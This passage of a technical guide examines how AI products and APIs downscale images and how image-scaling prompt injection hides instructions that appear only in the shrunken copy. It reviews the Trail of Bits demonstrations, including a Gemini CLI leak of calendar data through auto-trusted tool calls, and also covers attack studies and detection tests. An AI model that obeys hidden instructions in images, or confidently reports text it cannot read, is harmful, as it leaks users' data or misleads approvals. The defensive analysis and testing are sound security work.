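Provider documentation covers only what happens after an image reaches the provider. Apps that connect people to models often shrink images first, and their makers may mention it only in a forum reply or a line of release notes. An auditor should search for "compress", "quality" and "maximum dimension" as well as "resize", because users and developers describe the same behaviour in different words.

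Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, confirmed in a thread on its forum, *The Chat is compressing image attachments*, that it downscales images attached in chat. Users could not turn this off, and Cursor acknowledged that the interface did not make it clear. A user in the thread had not known that the assistant was working from a low-resolution copy. Saving the picture in the project folder for the assistant to read would not help, since the same limit applied.

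In another thread, *Attached image quality reduced*, a user had noticed the problem only by reopening the attachment in an earlier chat and finding it too blurred to read. A reply from Cursor put the limit at 1,024 pixels on the longest side. That limit would shrink the clerk's invoice to 724 × 1024 whichever model received it, so GPT-6 Astra's generous default would make no difference.

The limit may not be the same everywhere in Cursor. A user in the first thread reported that a web page captured at about 3066 × 28,800 pixels had shrunk to roughly 276 × 2600, with text under 3 pixels high. That is a reduction by a factor of 11, but the longest side is still well over 1,024 pixels. The two threads are good evidence that the resizing exists, but the user did not name the model or the editor version, so an auditor would have to measure the limit in the installed version.

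Anthropic's command-line coding tool also resizes images before sending them to the company's API. *Claude Code* (2026), a copy of the tool's release notes, records a correction in version 2.1.122, released on 28 April. The tool had been resizing images for newer models to 2,576 pixels per side instead of the correct maximum of 2,000. At 2,000 pixels, the clerk's invoice becomes 1414 × 2000, which the API does not resize. The footnote's type is then 19 pixels high, three fewer than the API's rule would allow. Before the correction, the tool's copy would still have exceeded the token limit, and the API would have shrunk it again.

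Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could process the same image file in two ways. Hawthorne (2026), in *Add under-development original-resolution view_image support*, describes a change to the function that lets the agent open an image. The function sent the image at its original resolution if the new feature was on and the model was recent enough. With the feature off, it kept resizing and re-encoding the image. An auditor who knew only that a team used Codex in March 2026 could not have determined which version the model received.

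GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot assistant can drop an image altogether. *Using image input with the Copilot SDK* explains that the software automatically resizes or lowers the quality of images that exceed the model's limits, and skips any that still do not fit. A product built on this toolkit could therefore show a person an attachment that the model never received. The toolkit was in public preview, and GitHub warned that its behaviour could change.

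A tool can record that it has shrunk an image. Zeyliger, in *shelley*, describes a change to a coding agent whose conversations used to get stuck when they contained many images and one was too large for Anthropic's API. The agent now shrinks such images and notes this in their descriptions. The note helps, but an auditor would still need to find out whether it appears on the user's screen or only in the material sent to the model.

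### PDF pages

Businesses send many invoices as PDFs, where resizes are harder to trace because a page may have no original width in pixels. A PDF page can store text and lines as drawing instructions, which let a viewer redraw it sharply at any zoom. To show the page to a model as a picture, software must first render it, or turn it into pixels, at a chosen size.

Anthropic renders PDF pages on its own servers, at dimensions the developer does not control. The company's formula for converting coordinates needs the original width and height, so it does not apply to these uploads. The setting that makes the API reject oversized images does not cover the PDF itself either. In the audit record, the size of the image the model received is unknown.

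By default, Gemini 3 models use 1,120 tokens for an image but 560 for a PDF page, so a clerk who saves her scan as a PDF may halve the number of tokens used for it without realising. Google considers 560 enough for most documents and reports that a higher setting rarely improves text recognition on standard ones. It is unclear whether a supplier's invoice with an 8-point footnote counts as standard.

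Google lists "native text" alongside the visual tokens for PDFs at Gemini 3's low, medium and high settings. If the file contains the footnote as text, the model may receive the words even when the picture of the page is too coarse to show them. A plain scan contains no such text. An auditor should therefore record whether a PDF is scanned or digital, because two pages that look identical on the clerk's screen may reach the model in different forms.

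### Changes that bring resizing back

A firm that moves its invoice assistant from Claude Opus 5.5 to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 also moves from Anthropic's larger image limits to its smaller ones, which shrinks the footnote's type from 22 pixels to 12. Five of the models Anthropic lists as supported have version numbers below 4.7, so the smaller limits affect current systems as well as old ones.

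The switch can also happen automatically. Anthropic is testing a fallback feature that lets developers name more than one model in a request. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot fits within the limits of the newer Claude models, but an older model would receive it at 1456 × 819. Unless the developer has told the API to reject oversized images, the size of the model input image may depend on which model answers.

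OpenAI's recent changes have mostly reduced shrinking instead. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that `auto` began to behave like `original` with GPT-5.5, released on 24 April 2026, and that GPT-5.6 accepted images at their original dimensions on the same setting from 9 July. A developer who upgraded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 without choosing a detail level would have started sending the clerk's invoice at full size. Switching back to GPT-5.4 to save money would bring the shrinking back, even if only the model's name changed in the request.

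A client may also shrink images to avoid an error when a conversation contains many of them. Anthropic applies a stricter limit on dimensions once a request contains more than 20 images, including those the application resends from earlier turns. Zeyliger gave this limit as 2,000 pixels per side, but Anthropic now advises keeping each side within 3,000. A tool that still uses the lower figure would discard more detail than the API now requires.

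The auditor's spreadsheet may still use an old formula. To price images for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic estimated their tokens as width × height ÷ 750, which gave about 1,334 for a 1000 × 1000 pixel image. The current formula gives 1,296. With a dated copy of each provider's page, the auditor can tell whether a calculation is out of date or was wrong from the start.

A provider can change how a model processes images without changing their dimensions. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which required no action from developers, and told them that some tasks might improve. A record of widths and heights would have been the same before and after the fix, so the date of an audit matters even when its measurements are still correct.

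## What tests have found

Researchers have tested what happens when shrinking an image removes text from the version the model receives, and when it reveals hidden text there. Tests of lost detail count how many questions a model answers correctly as its images become coarser. Tests of hidden text mostly count how often a model reads the text. Calling this an "attack" overstates the result, because a model can read an instruction without following it.

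### Accuracy when detail is lost

Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* compared five models at two image settings, low and auto, on MMMU-Pro Vision, a benchmark of 1,730 questions about images. It appeared on the website of OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to models from several providers through one interface. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. Each model answered each question once per setting.

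| Model | Accuracy at low | Accuracy at auto | Points lost at low | Cost per question, low | Cost per question, auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 79.0% | 13.8 | 5.1¢ | 4.5¢ |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.1% | 55.8% | 9.7 | 0.08¢ | 0.14¢ |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1% | 57.5% | 17.4 | 0.43¢ | 0.66¢ |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 80.1% | 2.2 | 2.96¢ | 2.80¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 78.4% | 2.9 | 9.53¢ | 11.12¢ |

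At the low setting, GPT-5.5 got about 239 more questions wrong than at auto, and its error rate rose by two-thirds. The source is a vendor's blog post and wasn't peer-reviewed, but the comparison is simple because only the setting changed. A gap of 13.8 percentage points over 1,730 questions is far too large to be chance. The Gemini results are less certain, because Gemini 3.5 Flash lost only 2.2 points and Pola dismisses differences of 1 to 2 points elsewhere in the test as noise.

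The OpenAI models probably lost more because their low setting discards more. According to Pola, who cites OpenAI's documentation, it reduces every image to fit 512 × 512 pixels. Gemini's low setting uses about 273 tokens per image, roughly a quarter of the default. One benchmark image, an engineering drawing of 2239 × 1279 pixels, would keep only about 5 per cent of its pixels when reduced to fit a 512-pixel square. The model has to pick the correct view from four that differ only in their hatching and hidden lines. GPT-5.5 chose correctly at the auto setting but not at low.

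OpenAI's low setting allows a much larger image on some models, such as GPT-5.4, so the table is better evidence about the settings than about any particular image size. It also leaves out the Claude models, so the clerk can't use it to judge how well an assistant reads her invoice at 924 × 1307 pixels.

Invoices consist mostly of text, and text and screenshots must account for most of the 13.8 points that GPT-5.5 lost at the low setting. Text images make up 76 per cent of the benchmark and screenshots another 19 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for all other types of image. Even if the low setting had turned every one of those answers from right to wrong, GPT-5.5 would have lost only about 5 points. Pola's post says that most questions, which are about text and screenshots, barely change with the level of detail. That can't be true of GPT-5.5, and Pola broke down accuracy by image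 type only for the Gemini models.

The same arithmetic weakens the post's most striking result for Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on charts and graphs rose from 78.6 to 91.7 per cent when the setting changed from low to auto, but at most a few dozen of the questions can have involved charts.

The test also shows that a model gains little by reasoning longer about a poor image. GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model, which generates tokens to work through a problem before it answers. It used 1,180 of these tokens per question at the low image setting and 730 at auto. When Pola kept the image setting at low and capped the model's reasoning, accuracy fell only from 65.2 to 63.9 per cent. The larger image, by contrast, raised accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points. This fits the proof by Cakiroglu and colleagues about images with identical reduced copies.

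Reasoning tokens cost more than image tokens, so the smaller images made GPT-5.5 more expensive to run. A million questions would have cost about $6,000 more at the low setting than at auto. Developers who use models without reasoning can still benefit from shrinking images. GPT-5.4 mini cost about 40 per cent less per question at low, and its average response time fell from 1,776 to 1,348 milliseconds.

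For an approval step, it is very important that a model reports when it can't read something. A multiple-choice benchmark can't measure this well, because a model that can't read the print either guesses correctly or gets the answer wrong. On the engineering drawing, GPT-5.5 reasoned for longer at the low setting and still gave a definite answer. An invoice assistant can reply that it can't read a footnote, but these results give no reason to rely on it doing so. If it doesn't, the clerk's approval screen will show an amount with no sign that the assistant had trouble reading the page.

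### Hidden text in working products

The Trail of Bits demonstrations of August 2025 succeeded against six products or interfaces. Five ran on Google's services: Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Gemini models; Vertex AI Studio, where developers try out models; Gemini's website; the Gemini API, reached through a separate command-line program; and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The sixth was Genspark, an AI assistant.

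Vertex AI Studio is the clearest case of a mismatch because it kept the high-resolution image on screen while the model received a smaller one. Even a careful user could not have learned about the hidden text from the displayed image. Trail of Bits points out the same problem in its demonstration on Genspark.

The Gemini CLI demonstration went furthest because it sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The user gave the tool an image that looked harmless and, with no preview, couldn't see the hidden text. The model then called tools supplied by Zapier, a service that connects apps, to take and send the data, and Gemini CLI never asked for permission.

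Gemini CLI didn't ask for confirmation because of a setting called "trust". According to its documentation, turning this setting on for a server skips every confirmation of that server's tool calls. The setting is off by default, but Trail of Bits used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which turned it on. Someone who used that configuration could have given up these confirmations without deciding to.

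Tool calls can run without the user's review in other ways too. One sample configuration in Gemini CLI's documentation has trust switched on. When Gemini CLI does ask for permission, the user can allow the call once, always allow that tool, or always allow the whole server. A user who tires of prompts and picks the last option has approved later calls without seeing them, including any that a hidden instruction might trigger.

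The demonstrations prove that the attack was possible in real products, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates, image sizes or count of failed attempts, so we can't tell how reliable it was. The firm says the problem extends far beyond the products it lists but names no others. It had to work out how each product resized images before choosing a suitable attack, so an image made for one product may well fail on another.

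Later descriptions add little evidence. According to the abstract of a talk at the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, Trail of Bits triggered unauthorised tool calls across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. The firm's original post describes the consequences of such calls only for Gemini CLI. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* covers the same demonstrations and reports no independent attempt to reproduce them.

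Google tightened how Gemini CLI handles trust in April 2026, but to fix a different flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker could plant a configuration file that might lead the tool to run the attacker's code in an automated software pipeline. Since the update, users must explicitly trust a folder before the tool can access configuration files there. As described, the fix doesn't change how images are resized.

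Folder trust could still have stopped the calendar leak in some circumstances. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, the program always asks before running a tool in an untrusted folder, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance, and it doesn't connect to Model Context Protocol servers such as Zapier's. But users have to trust a folder to get the program's full functionality. Once an accountant has trusted her working folder, these restrictions no longer apply there, even if a supplier sends a crafted image as an invoice and she saves it in that folder.

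### What *Chameleon* counted as success

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports some of the highest success rates for attacks that rely on scaling. Its software adjusted each image in response to the model's answers, and the tests used 20 images and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5 per cent, against an average of 32.1 per cent for attacks that don't adapt.

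Neither number appears in the paper's results, which show 87 successes in 100 trials for one version of the method, 91 in 100 for the other, and nothing for attacks that don't adapt. The comparison with 32.1 per cent is therefore not supported well enough for a builder to quote as an established finding. According to the abstract, the attack also reduced decision-making accuracy by over 45 per cent in multi-step tasks, but the results contain no such test.

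The definition of success is a bigger problem. A trial succeeded if the "injected prompt or adversarial goal was achieved", which could cover many things. Zeeshan and Satti also report a "decision manipulation rate", the share of cases in which an altered image led to an unintended classification or response. For both versions, this rate is the same as the success rate, 87 and 91 per cent, so it seems that any unintended answer may have counted as a success. If so, a model that mislabelled a distorted photograph was scored the same as one that followed a hidden instruction. For one of the five questions, the model had to identify anomalies or modifications, and it is hard to say what an unintended answer to that would be.

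The trials also gave the attack many chances. Each continued until it succeeded or reached 50 rounds. Suppose that a model gives an odd answer 4 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the attack. The chance of at least one odd answer in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

which happens to equal the lower of the two reported rates. This doesn't prove that the successes were accidents. To rule that out, Zeeshan and Satti could have put unaltered images through the same number of rounds and counted the odd answers, but they report no such control.

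The attack's success rate varied little with the resampling filter, ranging from 86 to 92 per cent across nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic. The paper presents this as evidence that the attack works on many systems. But an image that exploits one filter would often fail on another, and similar rates would also appear if the alterations simply confused the model at any size. The paper lists no scale factors that might help decide between these explanations, although it gives 4368 × 4368 pixels as an example source image size.

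Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but they measured the changes with a formula and didn't ask anyone to look at the images. In the worst case, the typical change to a pixel was about 56 on a scale from 0 to 255, which would be hard to miss on a mostly white invoice.

The paper suggests that this kind of search needs few calls to the model, with averages of 12.47 and 15.84 per trial. These figures are puzzling, because the first version needed 23.4 rounds on average and the published procedure calls the model in every round. The study is a reason to test for adaptive attacks, but its percentages are too uncertain to put in a risk assessment.

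### The same images at four sizes

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made 300 test images by combining 30 short hidden texts with 10 detailed scenes, such as foliage and woven material. They asked four models to describe each image and report any words in it, once at its full size of 512 × 512 pixels and once shrunk to 64 × 64. A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked whether each description contained the hidden text, without seeing the images.

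An attack counted as a success only if the model missed the text at 512 pixels and found it at the smaller size. At 64 pixels, the success rate was 60.33 per cent for GPT-4o, 57.67 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.67 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.33 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, an average of 58.75 per cent. The researchers chose the 300 images without using the models' answers, so they could not have raised the score by discarding failures.

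Zhao and colleagues then shrank the same images less. The attack's average success rate fell to 17.68 per cent at 128 pixels, 6.85 per cent at 224 and 5.60 per cent at 336. The models differed most at 128 pixels, where the attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.7 per cent of cases and on Gemini 3 Flash in 7 per cent. At 224 and 336 pixels, its success rate was no higher than 10.7 per cent on any model.

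These percentages measure how often models read the hidden words, so an attack counted as successful even if the model reported the words and did nothing about them. This is sensible to measure, since a model has to read an instruction before it can follow it, but the headline figure is not the chance that an assistant will misbehave.

The study also used models to decide whether the text was hidden at full size, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people would miss it. A person might notice a word that the model overlooked, especially in a small preview, so the test can't show how often these images would cause a mismatch.

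### How the tested sizes compare with current products

The study's scale factors cover much of the range found in current products. The table pairs each one with a similar case from the audit of the invoice or the 4K screenshot.

| Reduced image in the study | Scale factor | Average success | A similar scale factor in a product | Resulting image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% | 4K screenshot, GPT-6 Astra at low: 7.50 | 512 × 288 |
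| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% | Invoice in an app with a 1,024-pixel limit: 3.43 | 724 × 1024 |
| 224 × 224 | 2.29 | 6.85% | Invoice, Claude models before 4.7: 2.68 | 924 × 1307 |
| 336 × 336 | 1.52 | 5.60% | Invoice, Claude 4.7 and later: 1.53 | 1623 × 2296 |

The study's percentages don't transfer to the products because the products' images are four to eight times as wide, as the last column shows. None of the published size rules reduces a page or a screenshot to anything like 64 × 64 pixels, a size Zhao and colleagues describe as a stress test. If only the scale factor mattered, the success rate would be about 6 per cent for a clerk using a recent Claude model and above 50 per cent for a developer who chose GPT-6 Astra's low setting for screenshots.

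An image's size in pixels limits how much legible text the model can receive. An image 64 pixels wide has room for a few short words in large letters. The clerk's invoice still has legible paragraphs at 924 pixels, so a hidden instruction at that size could be long and specific. The larger images in current products therefore give an attacker more room for text than the study's images did.

The decline between 64 and 336 pixels may also be weaker evidence about larger images than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues tuned the images to work at 64 pixels and then measured the same images at other sizes. Images tuned for 336 pixels might do better at that size. This set of images lost most of its effect under mild shrinking, but that doesn't show that mild shrinking is safe.

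The resampling filter also makes the results harder to compare. The main tests all used Lanczos, a wide filter similar to bicubic. In a separate test with 100 images and another model, Zhao and colleagues tried area averaging as a defence, and the success rate fell only from 68 to 67 per cent. Their images behave like hybrid images, whose hidden content survives area averaging. So a builder can't apply the success rate for one type of crafted image to another, even at the same scale factor.

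Zhao and colleagues shrank the images themselves before sending them to the models, so their main test didn't involve any product's own resizing, and no product is known to match the conditions under which they measured their rates. Trail of Bits tested real products but gave no rates. The two sources establish that the danger is real, but neither provides a figure for how often an invoice assistant would read text hidden in a crafted invoice.

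### From reading to acting

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether hidden text would change what two models did when acting as agents. They put each image on a web page with ordinary buttons and fields, plus ten controls that stood in for things an attacker might want an agent to click. They counted an agent as compromised if it used one of those ten controls or typed text that served the attacker.

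| Result | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline images | Gemini 3 Flash, new images | GPT-4o, baseline images | GPT-4o, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reported the hidden text | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Agent was compromised | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |
| Both in the same run | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.00% | 3.67% |

Reading rose by 30 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 18 for GPT-4o, while compromised actions rose by 2 points or less. Zhao and colleagues conclude, reasonably, that the images can influence an agent but can't reliably hijack one.

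Even the small rise could easily be due to chance. If each column covers all 300 images, which fits the percentages, compromised runs rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o.

The images behind the baseline of about 2 per cent must have contained hidden text too. The paper doesn't describe them, but Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in more than a third of the runs that used them. The table therefore compares a stronger attack with a weaker one, and the rate of accidental clicks on a harmless page remains unknown.

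The agents were also told to inspect the image for hidden text, identify it, and use the page's controls to complete the task. Few businesses would give an invoice assistant such instructions, and they probably made the agents more likely to read the hidden text and click the controls. Some of the compromised runs may have been attempts to do what the user had asked. On the other hand, the hidden texts were only a few words long, and more detailed ones might have worked better.

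In the last row of the table, for the new images, the rate for both events together equals the rate for compromised actions, so every compromised run also had the hidden text written out in the agent's record. A reviewer could have found the cause of about 23 compromised runs by reading the log. The match between the two rates seems to conflict with the paper's remark that GPT-4o more often tried controls without fully stating the hidden text. The agents had been asked to report such text, though, and an agent not asked to do so might leave no trace of it.

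### A display fault, a permission setting or an obedient model

In the Gemini CLI calendar leak, the user couldn't see the image the model received, the settings allowed the tool calls without confirmation, and the model followed an instruction in the image. Any one of these could plausibly be called the cause, since each was necessary for the leak to happen as it did.

The case for blaming the display is strongest in Vertex AI Studio, where the user saw a different image from the one the model received. Showing the model's input image would have exposed the hidden text to anyone who looked before sending it. But that wouldn't help when an agent opens an image from a folder by itself and nobody is looking. A mismatch can also occur without images or resizing. Gemini CLI prepares two versions of every tool result, one for the model and a formatted one for the user, so the user could be reading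 something different from what the model receives.

The permission setting is the most obvious cause of the calendar leak. With trust turned off, Gemini CLI would have asked before each Zapier call unless the user had already chosen to always allow it, and a request to send calendar data to a strange address might have looked suspicious. Nobody has to understand image scaling for this safeguard to work. But it can't prevent a wrong answer that involves no tool call, and it helps little when the proposed action looks normal, such as a payment to a supplier who really has sent an invoice.

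Under the third diagnosis, scaling is just one way to deliver a prompt injection. A visible instruction could work on the same model, and hiding it only removes the user's chance to notice. Trail of Bits leans towards this view, since it puts general protection against prompt injection ahead of image-specific measures. The web-agent results partly support it. The agents read the hidden text far more often than they acted on it, so how a model responds to an instruction matters at least as much as whether the instruction gets through. Still, if a 4 per cent rate carried over to a real product, it would mean 40 compromised runs for every 1,000 crafted images.

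A crafted image could mislead even a model that never followed instructions in images. Suppose a clerk sees a total of €4,800 on an invoice, but the assistant receives a version with a total of €8,400. The assistant reads the invoice, as it should, and proposes to pay €8,400. Training the model to ignore commands wouldn't prevent this, because the image contains none. A confirmation prompt would help only if the clerk compared the two amounts.

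| Case | If the user saw the model input image | If the product asked before acting | If the model ignored instructions in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar leak | The user could read the hidden text before sending the image | The user could refuse to send the data | The leak would not happen |
| False total hidden in an invoice | The clerk could see the false total | The clerk could catch it by comparing amounts | No effect |
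| Footnote lost by accident | The clerk could see that the footnote is illegible | The clerk could catch it by checking the footnote | No effect |

The permission setting is most to blame for the calendar leak, because it was the last barrier and was easy to keep in place. But that diagnosis fits approvals in general poorly. The clerk's product already requires her approval before it pays, and she can still approve €4,800 when the supplier is owed €3,600. No attacker is involved, and the model follows only her instructions. Of the three diagnoses, only the display fault covers her case, which is probably far more common than a crafted image, since invoices with small print arrive every day.

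## Testing a system for the mismatch

A product team can check whether the clerk and the assistant see the same page by capturing the image its own software sends. The check requires a test page, two people to read the copies, and some arithmetic if the provider shrinks the image again. Detecting crafted images from strangers is harder, and the results are less certain.

### Capturing and comparing the two images

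1. Make up an invoice with an 8-point footnote, and list every item that could change a decision, such as the payee, total, deposit and due date.
2. Upload it the way a customer would, through the real app with its default settings.
3. When the approval screen appears, take a screenshot and note the window size and zoom. Take another after enlarging the page.
4. Log the request at the last point before it leaves the product's own systems, and save the exact bytes of the image in it.
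5. Measure the saved image, apply the provider's published size rule, and shrink the image to the resulting dimensions.
6. Give the screenshots to one person and the shrunken copy to another, and have each type out what they can read.
7. Check both transcripts against the list. Any item that only one person could read is a mismatch.

Step 4 requires the bytes in the request rather than the file in the product's database, because a later stage may have shrunk the image. If the request contains a link instead of an image, the team should save whatever the link returns at the time of the request.

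Step 6 needs two people because someone who has already read the footnote at full size may recognise it in the blurred small copy. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) used a similar typing test with ten people and 300 images, each containing two pieces of text. At 512 × 512 pixels, people read both in 96 per cent of images. At 64 × 64, they read one 98.7 per cent of the time and never read the other. People can therefore detect lost text quite reliably, as long as they see the small copy.

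The provider's token count gives a rough check on step 5. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) calculated how many tokens each image should use under four vendors' rules, and their predictions matched the reported counts for every test page of printed text that the services accepted. But a matching count doesn't prove the exact size. At 924 × 1307 pixels, the clerk's invoice uses 1,551 tokens on the older Claude models, and a 900 × 1290 copy would use the same number.

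Anthropic's token-counting service offers a firmer check. It supports the option to reject oversized images, so a team can learn before running the model whether the API would shrink an image. If so, the service returns an error message with the largest dimensions that fit. It can check only images embedded in the request, not linked images or PDF pages.

### When the provider does not name its filter

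A size rule gives the dimensions of the model input image but not its pixel values. Anthropic's sample code calls the Pillow library's resize function without naming a filter, and the company's guide doesn't say whether its servers do the same. The team's copy from step 5 therefore has the right dimensions but only approximates the image the model receives.

For ordinary documents, the team can make the smaller copy several times, with a different filter each time. If a reader can read the deposit in every copy, the choice of filter probably doesn't matter. If only some copies show it, the team should assume that the model may not receive it.

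This works much less well for crafted images. An image-scaling attack may reveal its hidden content under only one filter at one exact size, so even if five copies look innocent, a sixth may show something else.

### A ladder of text sizes

A text ladder works like an optician's chart. The team prints short codes at a series of sizes and finds the smallest size the model can read. Random codes are best because the model can't guess them from context.

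Vohra and Xu placed five-character codes on plain images, using 20 codes for each combination of ten text sizes and four image sizes. They measured text by the height of its capital letters, which is about 70 per cent of the type size in most fonts. The clerk's footnote is in 33-pixel type, so its capitals and digits are about 23 pixels high. The table shows the height, in pixels of the original image, of the smallest capitals that each model read correctly half the time.

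| Model and setting | 1024 × 768 image | 4096 × 3072 image | 8000 × 6000 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (equivalent to default) | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Based on these figures, the models should be able to read the footnote. The clerk's scan has fewer pixels than the 4096 × 3072 image, and its capitals are at least two and a half times as tall as any of these models needed to read text in that image.

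However, a payment needs a much stricter standard than reading codes correctly half the time. Even 20 correct codes out of 20 would be weak evidence of reliability, since a model that misreads one code in eight would still read all 20 correctly about 7 per cent of the time.

Real scans are also harder to read than clean print. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, tested models on computer-generated charts, and most got at least 90 per cent of characters right down to a height of about 5 pixels. On phone videos of packaging, books and other everyday objects, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels. (Even 90 per cent is poor for money. If errors are independent, a model at that level would read all four digits of €1,200 correctly only about two times in three.)

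The footnote's digits are about 9 pixels high in the copy that older Claude models receive and 15 in the newer models' copy, so both fall between Tang and Shin's two limits. An office scan is probably easier to read than a shaky video but harder than a clean chart. To find out, the team should print the ladder on paper, scan it with the kind of scanner its customers use, and upload it through the product.

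The ladder should also be on a page as large as the real documents, because a test on a small crop can underestimate the letter size the model needs. Qwen needed letters of 9.0 pixels on the 4096 × 3072 image, compared with 5.4 on the smallest image, even though the service that ran it didn't shrink the larger one.

The team should count wrong answers separately from admissions that the text is unreadable. Vohra and Xu found that models rarely claimed to have read codes that were far too small. Results differed on multiple-choice questions about photographs, where a model can always make a plausible guess. When shrinking had probably removed the detail a question asked about, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 per cent of cases, and the two Claude models in 5 to 9 per cent. A model can also guess a plausible amount for a blurred invoice total, so the team should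 test some ordinary-looking amounts as well as random codes.

### A fine regular pattern

A page of fine stripes shows whether a resize causes aliasing. Suppose one black pixel column is followed by two white ones all the way across a page 2480 pixels wide, which makes about 827 stripes. A copy 924 pixels wide is too small to show them. With good anti-aliasing, it should be an almost even grey. If the filter simply picks pixels at intervals, the copy shows about

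924 − 827 = 97

broad stripes that were never on the page.

The team should run this test on its upload app and server, where it can open the resized image. It can't open the provider's copy, and a model's description of a striped page would be poor evidence of the pixels the model received. Broad stripes in a resized image are a warning that the resize is also vulnerable to image-scaling attacks.

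### Shrink, enlarge and compare

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple test for crafted images. The software shrinks the image to the model's input size, enlarges it to its original dimensions, and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photograph comes back blurred but recognisable, while an image crafted for an image-scaling attack comes back as the hidden picture.

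To compare the two versions, the software subtracts each pixel value from its counterpart, squares the difference and averages the squares. This is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1 ÷ n) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixel values, and aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding values in the two versions. The software flags any image whose error exceeds a threshold.

A team doesn't need examples of attacks to set the threshold. Kim and colleagues scored 1,000 clean images and chose a value that 1 per cent of them exceeded. On images from a different collection, that threshold caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean images. The check took about 11 milliseconds per image on an ordinary office computer.

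The published procedure flags scores at or above the threshold. This is correct for mean squared error, but the procedure applies the same rule to SSIM, an alternative measure on which a higher score means the images are more alike. Anyone who copies the procedure and uses SSIM would therefore flag the wrong images.

This method can't detect the clerk's lost footnote because it averages the squared differences between pixels over the whole page. When Kim and colleagues did use attack examples to set the threshold, the best value was about 1,715. The largest possible squared difference is 255², or 65,025, so even if pixels flipped from black to white, the change would have to cover 2.6 per cent of the page to reach that threshold. One full line of 8-point type takes up less than 1 per cent of an A4 page. The method is suited to detecting one whole picture hidden in another, such as a wolf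 in a picture of a sheep.

### Looking for the grid

An image-scaling attack alters pixels that lie on a regular grid. In their 2023 paper on detection, Quiring and colleagues look for this grid in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly each repeating pattern is present. If a page shrinks to 924 pixels across, the altered pixels form a pattern that repeats 924 times across the original. One method, peak spectrum, measures whether the spectrum is unusually strong where such a grid would appear. Another, peak distance, measures how close the strongest nearby points are to those places.

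Kim and colleagues had also used the spectrum, but they counted bright points wherever they occurred. Ordinary images can have such points too, and Quiring and colleagues give the example of a car's radiator grille. The stripe page from the previous test is a good way to check a detector for this kind of false alarm.

A third method repairs the image by replacing each pixel the filter relies on with the median of its neighbours, then compares the result with the original. The repair removes the hidden content from a crafted image but hardly changes a clean one.

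Quiring and colleagues set each method's threshold for a 1 per cent false alarm rate on one set of images, then tested the method on another set. Half the test images were clean, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | Accuracy, whole hidden picture | Accuracy, small hidden change | Against an attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 81% | Fails |
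| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 90% | Fails, though hiding a whole picture costs some quality |
| Median repair, whole image | 99.8% | 50% | Should hold |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare (MSE) | 98.5% | 50% | Should hold |
| Repair, compared patch by patch at full size | 96.5% | 76% | Uncertain |
| Counting bright points | 50% | 50% | Not tested |

The expectation that these checks should hold against attackers who adapt to them is based partly on argument. Enlarging uses every pixel of the small copy, so an attacker has nowhere to hide the content again. Earlier tests also showed that the repair filters withstand such attackers. Quiring and colleagues recommend combining methods that analyze the frequency spectrum with methods that compare pixels. They also advise using detection alongside prevention, since a detector may miss an attack that a better filter would have blocked.

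The column for small changes matters most for invoices, but its results may be optimistic. One of the hidden changes was a black square covering about 0.4 per cent of the reduced image, and a single altered digit in an invoice total would cover far less.

The methods also require the team to know the size of the model input image, and most require knowing the filter. A team could run a detector for several possible filters, but six independent runs, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would flag about 6 per cent of clean images.

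### Transcribing the image at several sizes

A hybrid image would probably pass these checks, because its hidden word doesn't depend on a grid of altered pixels. Zhao and colleagues found that five defences hardly helped against images of this kind: area averaging, a median filter, JPEG compression followed by averaging, blurring and random masking. The attacks succeeded 67 to 69 per cent of the time with these defences, compared with 68 per cent with no defence.

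They then built ScaleGuard, which compares the text a model finds at different sizes.

1. Make one copy of the image at 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, at 256, 128 and 64 pixels with three filters each.
2. Have a model transcribe any text in all ten.
3. Look for text that is missing from the large copy but appears consistently in the small ones.
4. Reject the image if enough of the small copies agree.

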